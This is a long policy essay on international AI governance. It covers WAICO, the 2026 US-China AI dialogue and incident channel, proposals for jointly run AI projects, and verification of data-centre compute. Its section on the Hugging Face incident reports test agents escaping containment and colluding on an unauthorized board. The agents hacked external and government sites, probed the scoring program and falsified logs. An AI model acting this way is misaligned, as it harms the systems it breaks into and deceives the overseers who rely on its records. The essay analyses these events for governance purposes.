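Because the United States is not a member, WAICO cannot limit the companies that have most of the world's AI computing power. It could in principle limit Chinese companies. But if China stopped training its most capable models while American companies continued, China would be cooperating alone, which is its worst outcome in both payoff tables. If the Chinese government wanted to stop anyway, it could order its companies to do so without an international organization.

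Nothing China has published suggests that it would allow outside inspection of its unreleased AI models. If it did, engineers from countries such as Brazil or Kenya could examine the models and report whether the developers had tested them properly. This would give other countries better evidence about Chinese AI than they have now, and might make an American promise of restraint easier to defend in Washington.

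Members have more power as buyers. The 37 known signatories have a combined population of over three billion, more than half of it outside China, and American companies sell AI services in many of these countries. If members agreed to bar public bodies from using any model that had failed a common set of tests, developers in both China and the United States would have a reason to run those tests. Members could also test models in Swahili, Indonesian or Portuguese, since developers may have checked safeguards less carefully in these languages than in English or Chinese. Such a rule would affect only the models companies sell, so it would do little about loss of control over models they train or use internally.

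WAICO might be most useful in dealing with the risks of open models, since many of them come from China, its host. Members could ask Chinese developers to test whether a model gives serious help with biological weapons before publishing the weights, and to withhold those that do. The United States would benefit even though it is not a member, and China would lose few sales. But an organization that promotes open-source software would have to oppose the release of some of the best models, and poorer members might see this as a new form of the exclusion they faced before.

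Zhang fears that the two powers' approaches will harden into competing international systems. If WAICO and the American-backed institutes develop incompatible tests, a company could pass whichever is easier, and each side could dismiss the other's warnings as propaganda. Countries that work with both groups, as Kenya already does, could reduce this danger by running both sets of tests on the same models and publishing the differences in the results.

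Even Xiao does not suggest that WAICO can manage the gravest risks. After listing loss of control, cyberattacks, biological misuse and military instability, Xiao says the two leading powers need to talk directly about safety standards, risk evaluation and communication in a crisis.

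## The US-China talks on AI in 2026

American and Chinese officials began talking directly about AI before WAICO existed. In 2026 Trump and Xi discussed it at three summits, where they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. After the last summit, American officials described two further understandings, one on military AI and one on "joint guardrails", but both are known only from spoken remarks.

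### Human control of nuclear weapons

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chip controls. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. He knows the subject well but was not a neutral observer. Geopolitechs agrees that China's Foreign Ministry was in charge but adds that the science and industry ministries also took part. It suggests Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship.

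That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House added that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* in Slovakia's Pravda. The statement did not provide for further talks or any way to check compliance.

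This promise was easy to make, because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war for him. The lack of inspectors mattered little, because neither country would gain much by breaking the promise. It also leaves a lot out, since AI may still analyse the radar and satellite data that warn of an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond and only a machine's assessment to go on would still be keeping the promise, because he would formally have made the decision himself.

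McGuire calls the promise sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one". He sees no other military capability for which the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's long summary of the visit, published by China's Foreign Ministry as *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), covered trade, Taiwan and student exchanges but did not mention AI. Four days later, in response to a reporter's question about AI, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on it. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said the two countries should work together so that AI serves the "common welfare of the international community".

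The White House had not formally announced a dialogue by then. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible but hard to agree on with a competitor, and that the United States was far ahead. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", which include terrorists and criminals. The protocol would protect both governments from third parties without limiting what either could build, a much narrower aim than Guo's.

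In early September, ministers from the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of the world's largest economies, met in North Carolina and endorsed American guidelines called the Carolina Principles. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that under the principles, governments should avoid creating new regulators for AI and consider the downsides of delaying useful products. China endorsed the principles although its rules for chatbots are stricter than those of the United States. The principles are not binding, so China did not have to change its rules. The same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster criticized Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China.

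Negotiators also discussed AI in the trade talks before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). McGuire had advised the administration to keep safety talks strictly separate from export controls, since he expects Beijing to use any dialogue to ask for chips. Keeping the two separate is harder when trade negotiators also discuss AI.

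After the Washington summit ended on 25 September, the two governments published nearly identical sentences on AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in full. Both texts describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese text. The Americans called the dialogue the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and the Chinese called it the AI Dialogue.

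Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said that he and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry did not confirm this. It said that China "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using its own wording.

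The disagreement was polite but could cause trouble later. An official who took "SI incident" to mean one involving AI far beyond human ability might decide that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers did not qualify. The Chinese wording, "AI incident", avoids this problem but is also vague, since it could cover anything from a cyberattack to a chatbot giving bad advice.

The two leaders disagreed much more about how far the cooperation should go. According to China's account of the talks, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year and added that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.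 McGuire puts the lead at eight months, and Asia Society estimated it at two to three months.

### What Shenzhen settled

On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said work on the dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The table shows what each side has said about the four results officials have claimed since September.

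| Result | American account | Chinese account | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Written statement, September | Written statement, September | Public agenda |
| Incident channel | Written statement, September | Written statement, September | Definition of an incident, operating rules |
| Humans involved in major military action | Bessent's television interview, 20 November | Xi asked in general terms that AI stay under human control | Written text, definition of "major", means of checking |
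| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference, 20 November | Xi called for coordination against security risks | Content and timetable |

The military understanding would be the most important of these if it were firm. VOA, the American government broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Bessent's account alongside Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks. The Xinhua report mentions human control of AI but not military operations.

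Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. The first version could forbid the ship from letting a computer fire on its own, while the second would probably allow it. Neither version defines involvement. An officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in ten minutes is involved, but has an average of only three seconds to consider each target.

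Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He said that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to keep human review short. He added that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two governments could work on such scenarios together before agreeing on any rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

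Trump's announcement was vaguer still. He said the technology "may be too super", so he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ. This was a change of tone from May, when he said that guardrails and competition did not go together well. But he had also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not permit any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are a private arrangement between the two governments. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, expects something like this. He says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

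The leaders could put more in writing when they had a reason to. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks.

### The Hugging Face incident

An attack in July 2026 is a realistic example of what the incident channel could be used for. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers around the world publish and download AI models.

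METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in an article on the planned channel that the agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done.

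The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Later incidents involved government systems. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into several American government sites.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Chinese officials could have spent nine days watching hundreds of programs work together from American computers without knowing why. They might reasonably have suspected the American government, which would not have known the reason either.

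### How the channel would work

Governments can only share information about incidents they know of. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A company that discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the attack could therefore wait until 4 August to report it, three weeks after the attack ended. For a channel between the two governments to prevent a crisis, companies would need to report incidents to their national government within hours.

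The two sides would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo suggests a low threshold, under which they would report any case of an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack in the example would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning and lets both sides learn from near misses. But it also produces more reports, and a rival can learn something about the sender's systems from each one, so governments would be more tempted to withhold them.

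Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff to interpret messages. They could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies, and would compare the attack with the sender's description and check that it stopped when the sender claimed to have shut the agents down. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should be reported quickly to the two leaders. Staff also need permission to respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

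A useful notice would include when the incident began, which networks it affected, whether it was still going on and how to block it. It would not need to include the model's weights or training methods. The hardest detail to handle is the software flaw that the agents exploited. The victim needs to know about it, but the receiving government could use it for its own attacks until engineers repair it everywhere. One solution would be to immediately send instructions for blocking the attack and describe the flaw after the repair. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

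A government might also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, but at first the two can look the same to the victim. A single notice would not be enough to tell them apart. The sender's record in earlier incidents would help, as would its willingness to let the victim's engineers question the engineers at the company involved.

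The channel should carry questions as well as notices. OpenAI found the cause of the July attack four days after the victim went public. If Chinese officials could have asked on the first day whether the activity came from an American company, and the US government had been required to ask American labs, the answer might have come much sooner.

### Research that rivals could share

Bessent expects the two countries to exchange testing methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which safety work a country can share without helping its rival. Its criteria are whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It finds that research on verification and work on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

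Protocols are rules for doing something safely. After the July attack, for example, engineers from both countries could work out how to isolate agents during a hacking test and how quickly to cut them off if they escape. Adopting these rules would make a rival less likely to cause an accident without making its models more capable. Tests for dangerous knowledge are harder to share, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal which steps are difficult and how to get past them.

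Verification suits joint work because neither country would trust a device the other had designed alone. Engineers might look for a way to show that a data centre was not training a very large model, without revealing what it was doing instead. But each side would learn something about how the other's chips and networks could be attacked, so they might prefer to work on ordinary commercial hardware.

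Agreeing on definitions would reveal even less. The two sides could define "incident", "agent" and "unauthorized access" in both languages, with an example of each. They would also have to agree whether the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, includes political security. Otherwise, Beijing could report a chatbot's criticism of the government through a channel that Washington expected to be used for reports of escaped agents.

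### As much as the rivalry allows?

After the Washington summit, McGuire said its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it will not accept limits that would prevent that. He wants Washington to keep talking about safety while tightening export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then, he argues, fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would expect Washington to use its better models to detect any cheating.

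McGuire's account of the present fits the record, since nothing the two governments have put in writing would delay either country's next AI model. His remedy, a longer American lead, is less convincing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wide lead makes the follower less willing to pause. McGuire also says that an agreement would be impossible to verify today. A longer lead would change that only if better AI models could detect secret training that inspectors and satellites had missed, and nobody has shown that they could.

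The Cold War partly supports his view. He points out that Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing before the Cuban missile crisis, but nine months after it, in 1963, they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States then had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so a weaker power can accept some limits. But the two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers.

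Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but she told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. Little in the two years after the 2024 talks supports this view. The two governments had agreed to meet again, yet Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about resuming the talks, and chip controls dominated the relationship. New dangers probably did more to revive the dialogue in 2026 than trust built in the earlier talks. Bessent announced the plan in May just after describing sudden jumps in the power of American models, and the incident channel followed the summer's escapes.

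The trust that small agreements can build is also limited. A government gives up little by warning a rival about an accident, and the warning may prevent a retaliation that nobody wants. Giving such warnings reliably shows that a government will keep promises that serve its interests, but it is weaker evidence that the government would stop a training run that might put it ahead. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a record of honest notices would raise each side's estimate that the other will cooperate, but probably not by enough to support a pause.

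Sisson's argument is stronger if the foundation consists of working arrangements. To run the channel, each government would need companies that report incidents, staff who can judge the reports and definitions that both sides accept. A treaty limiting dangerous training would also need these, which take years to build. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about risks and what each country can do within its own system. Neither government needs the other's permission to start work at home, so the rivalry does not limit that work.

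Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Leaders at the summit are also due to adopt the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new AI regulators. An incident channel needs an office in each country that can demand reports from companies. The obvious US candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models before release but relies on voluntary agreements with the companies.

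## Proposals for one jointly run AI project

Several groups of researchers want governments to build AI together in a project that its members would own and run jointly. Nothing that Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 would have their countries do this. Most of the researchers' proposals borrow from either CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, or Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964.

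### A laboratory and a satellite network

Twelve European countries founded CERN because none of them could afford particle accelerators to match the American ones, and their young physicists were leaving for the United States. They also wanted former enemies to work together. CERN's convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the organization to make its results public. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote in the governing council, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as Estonia. Members can accept this because a discovery about particles seldom gives one of them an advantage over the rest. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the only effect on CERN in between was the loss of a contributor.

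In the early 1960s the United States had the best communications satellites and could have built a worldwide network alone, but it chose to share one with other countries through Intelsat. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford research nonprofit Forethought, explains why. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, and Washington wanted a quick success that would also win it influence in developing countries. The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, which would mainly have served rich countries. The United States also needed other governments to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their soil. The Europeans considered building a rival system, found that they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

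The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), which governments began signing in August 1964, gave members ownership of the satellites in proportion to what they paid, and votes in proportion to their shares. The United States started with 61 per cent, Britain with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

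The United States could pass ordinary decisions with its own votes. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 per cent of the votes. If a dispute over a budget, contract or launch lasted more than 60 days, that requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so with their support the United States could then override a European objection. Countries that joined later could receive no more than 17 per cent in total, so the American share, initially 61 per cent, could not fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

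Governments reached this agreement only two years after Congress authorized the project, and Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for favourable early terms. From 1973 the new terms capped the US share of votes at 40 per cent, and COMSAT later lost its role as Intelsat's manager. The Soviet Union set up its own network, which stayed small.

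A satellite network, like the internet's address system, becomes more useful to everyone as more countries connect. This was a large part of why the United States shared its network, but it applies much less to AI. Forethought points instead to American dependence on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for AI chips as a reason to share. The United States needed no foreign technology for its satellites.

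### Several plans called "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different projects. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, applied it to a €20 billion fund for very large data centres where European scientists and companies could train models. Users would share the equipment but do their own research. A month earlier the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, had proposed a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. European Union countries would form its core, with partners such as Britain and Canada. Both plans would help Europe catch up with the United States and China, so someone who sees AI as a race for dominance could support them too.

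A narrower version would work only on safety. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues described an "AI Safety Project" that would give researchers from many countries large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. They cautioned that companies might refuse access to protect their secrets, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they could do the most good.

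CERN's rules suit this safety project best. The project's members could publish nearly everything and give each country one vote, because published safety knowledge is the part of AI closest to a public good. A laboratory that built the most capable models could not publish them without also giving them to criminals and hostile armies. It would have to keep the weights secret and choose who could use them, so it would have little in common with CERN.

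### A monopoly on the most capable AI

A CERN for AI would not stop anyone else from building dangerous systems. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a joint laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have been the only owner of uranium mines. Member states of this Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would ban all other development of such AI, keep the models in one highly secure facility and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Companies could still develop narrow AI, for example to read medical scans.

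The consortium would concentrate on safety, and with no competitors it could take as long as it needed. But the proposal deliberately sets aside whether governments would accept the ban and what rules would enforce it. Only the countries that sign would impose the ban, so one capable country that stayed out could restart the race. The proposal also has no voting formula, so it is unclear which members would control the only advanced AI in existence.

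### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a detailed design for a joint project. It tentatively favours such a project but warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares later. China could also buy shares, and Taiwan would not be a founder, to make China more likely to join.

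The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Members would agree not to train any other model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations without the project's approval. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, running at a typical 40 per cent of its maximum speed, would take nearly ten months to do that many calculations.

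Half of the data centres would be in the United States. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part of them, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed.

Countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted use of the models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, as long as they stayed "in good standing". To do so, they would have to show that they had not trained models above the limit without permission and had not attacked a member. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from trade in AI and AI-made products.

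### When the leading state keeps a veto

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

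A state can block a decision when the others do not have enough votes to pass it without that state. Under a two-thirds rule, any share above one third is therefore a veto:

| Leading state's share of votes | Decision by simple majority | Decision by two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | It can pass it alone | It can pass it alone |
| 52% | It can pass it alone | It can block it, but needs 15 more points to pass it |
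| 40% | The others can outvote it | It can block it |
| 30% | The others can outvote it | The others can outvote it |

If all the shares carry votes, 52 per cent lets the United States decide everyday business and block any major decision. To pass a major decision with only the founders' votes, it would need all eight other founders, for a total of 67 per cent.

Forethought gives companies no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent for sale, or if nobody had bought any of it yet, only the other 77 per cent would count in votes. The United States' 52 per cent would then be 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority without allies. Only the requirement that six founders agree would restrain the United States, and the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note omits it.

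The veto is meant to persuade the United States to join, since it could go ahead alone. By joining, it would pay somewhat over half of the cost instead of all of it. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, so the saving could be very large. The United States would also secure its supply of chips and gain researchers who might refuse to work on a purely American project. Allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that make the chips.

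Even with a veto, the United States would take a risk by joining. It would have agreed not to train such models elsewhere, and could then be unable to use its best model because four allies would not approve it. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI and already coordinates chip supplies with allies through Pax Silica, so it has little reason to accept this. Forethought thinks that could change if American leaders came to believe AI was about to improve itself very quickly, although it considers that less likely than not.

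The offer to China is much weaker. If China bought the entire 23 per cent and won over every country in good standing, it would have 33 per cent of the votes, just short of the third it would need to block a major decision. It could join for the profits and the promise about sovereignty, but it would have to trust its rival's coalition to keep that promise. Forethought concedes that a project led by democracies is less likely to include China than one under the UN, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

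### Plan A

In July 2026 *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. It presents this "Plan A" as a scenario that it recommends rather than predicts.

Plan A is less of a joint project than the other proposals. Companies in both countries would keep developing their own models, and each government would regulate its own companies. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could inspect. They would also raise a common limit on AI capabilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the best human experts until researchers knew how to control more capable AI. Companies would have to publish how they train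 their models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to Plan A, argues that China might agree because it is losing the race and the deal would guarantee it a tie. An agreement to halt development would instead leave China behind. But a tie is a poor offer to the United States, which is ahead, and Plan A assumes that a wise American president would propose the deal out of fear that nobody could control the AI that was coming.

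The main designs compare as follows:

| | CERN for AI, safety version | MAGIC (2023) | Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any willing country | Countries that sign | US and eight allies; others can buy in | US and China, then others |
| Model weights | Companies keep them and lend access | In one secure facility | Encrypted and divided among founders | Companies keep them in inspected data centres |
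| Voting | One vote each, if it copied CERN | No formula | By share, two thirds for major decisions | None; governments bargain |
| Benefits | Published research | Shared fairly among signatories | Profits by share, 10% for countries in good standing | Models open to all, a share of new wealth for other countries |
| Outsiders | Can read the results and compete | Not bound by the ban | Rewarded for stopping, otherwise cut off | Join as near-powerless observers |
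| Verification | None needed | Details left open | Checks on large training runs | Chip tracking and inspected data centres |

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A in detail for lacking a voting rule. It quotes a scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives in. The critic doubts that either country would sign an agreement that left such disputes to brute force. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still be much better than the present situation.

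Two equal partners would each insist on a veto, so a voting formula would not help much, but they could decide beforehand what happens when they disagree. They could ban each new training method until both approve it, in which case a deadlock would slow AI development. Allowing each method until both agree to ban it would instead let the more reckless partner decide whenever they deadlock.

### Checking what a data centre computes

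Every plan that limits outsiders or rivals needs a way to check how they use their chips. A UN (2025) briefing on verification explains that computing power is suitable for inspection because it can be measured and few companies have enough of it to train the most capable models. Inspectors also need to know whether a data centre is running models for customers or training a forbidden one, but its owner will not want to show them private data or model weights.

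*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a device to every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. For each piece of data, the device calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors keep the hashes and the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes and demand the matching data. If the owner has changed or invented any of it, its hash will not match the one the inspectors kept.

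*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design in which the owner would send the data to computers in a sealed facility with no outside connection, rather than to the inspectors. These computers can repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results, and the inspectors need to learn only whether the check succeeded.

The inspectors can check a small sample because the owner does not know which records they will choose. If one record in a thousand is false and the inspectors check 3,000 at random, the chance that all 3,000 are genuine is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

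According to Astral Codex Ten, such technology could be ready in one or two years. An interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) gives an estimated initial cost of less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre. These estimates come from people who want the plan to happen, and nobody has tried the method in a data centre run by a hostile government.

It also works only on data centres that inspectors know about. Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If a country had ten million chips, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, more than the 100,000 that leading companies have used to train models. Plan A calculates that a secret project of this kind would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, because the open projects would be so much larger. But the plan also requires the open projects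 to publish their methods, which the secret one could copy, and it concedes that a discovery like the one in the 2031 scene would help hidden projects.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects detailed checks on mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles. An agreement covering large training runs could therefore leave each army free to use the AI it already had.

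### Objections to building AI together

A project that held the only advanced AI would have enormous power, and its leaders might use it against other countries or their own citizens. Forethought counts this among its main hesitations, but argues that a project run by several democracies would be safer than one controlled by a single government, because each democracy would insist on protection from the others. This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner's plan, but a weaker one against having several regulated companies, which could check each other without anyone holding a monopoly.

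Plan A spreads advanced AI among many companies and countries but gives governments the means to monitor people. If people use AI for most of their work, devices that record what goes in and out of data centres could record most of what people do. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A would guarantee full privacy only on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, and would ban new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run unobserved. A commenter there added that whoever carried out such a plan would always prefer a version that gave them more power. The plan's author answered that the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open models. If so, both restrictions should be dropped, because voters are unlikely to accept them.

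With only one project, a single mistake could also ruin everything. Whether this is worse than competition depends on the kind of mistake. Five independent developers, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, have a combined risk of 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6 per cent. A joint project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. For mistakes that can be noticed and repaired, several developers are better, because one can find what another has missed. A joint project could keep part of this advantage by paying rival teams to look for faults in its models.

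More members also means more people who can steal or leak secrets. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to the American bomb project from an ally. Dividing the encrypted weights among members, as Forethought suggests, protects the stored copy. But computers have to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that seized a data centre while the model was running might get all the weights. The shutdown switches are supposed to prevent this. They would need careful rules, because if each founder could use them alone, a single founder such as New Zealand, or a hacker who had broken into its system, could stop the project.

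A slow joint body could harm people by delaying new medicines and cheaper goods. Forethought accepts that bureaucracy is a danger but says a joint project's larger training runs would probably speed up development overall. Kokotajlo argues that even if AI never improved beyond its present level, it would change the world over the next twenty years about as much as the internet did. In his scenario, change is much faster, and the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s. The case for accepting a delay should not depend on that figure, which comes from the group's own model. It is enough that existing AI would keep spreading while only the most capable systems were limited.

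The hardest problem is what happens when a member leaves. An Intelsat member could withdraw by giving three months' notice and paying what it owed. A country that left an AI project would keep its engineers' knowledge and any chips on its territory. Kokotajlo says that if a deal broke down after some years, the new race would be faster than the old one, because the world would by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

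Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. It suggests shutdown switches that the rival controls, or building the data centres in third countries. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, which each side's rival could destroy without attacking its homeland and starting a world war.

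This would slow a new race, but it would also give each country power over the other's economy. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a country less dependent on AI could gain by destroying everyone's data centres, for reasons unrelated to safety. As with deterrence by sabotage, experts would probably disagree about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous. Washington and Beijing have not even put their understanding on military AI in writing, so they are very unlikely to give each other the power to shut down their data centres.

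### Common limits instead of a common project

Governments could also agree on limits and leave development to individual countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and dangerous research, while people keep using today's safe applications. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that each country regulate its own developers, that an international agency monitor the regulators, and that countries without approved rules be barred from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also lead a public-private project, but the limits do not depend on it.

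Common limits would require much less of governments than a joint project would. Governments would not have to share their best methods, agree on how to divide votes or decide what values a joint AI should have. Their laboratories would remain separate, so a flaw in one would not automatically be shared by the others. A joint project with a monopoly would need the same inspections and ban on large training runs elsewhere, because without them it would be just one more competitor. It would therefore not avoid the problem of verification.

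A joint project is more difficult than a limit on AI development alone, but it gives members a share in the result. Under a limit alone, a country that cheats successfully might gain everything, while one that complies gets only safety. If each country already owned part of the most capable AI, secretly building another would be less tempting. A joint project also settles who may develop AI further once it is safe. A limit leaves that undecided, so countries just below it could start racing on the day it ended.

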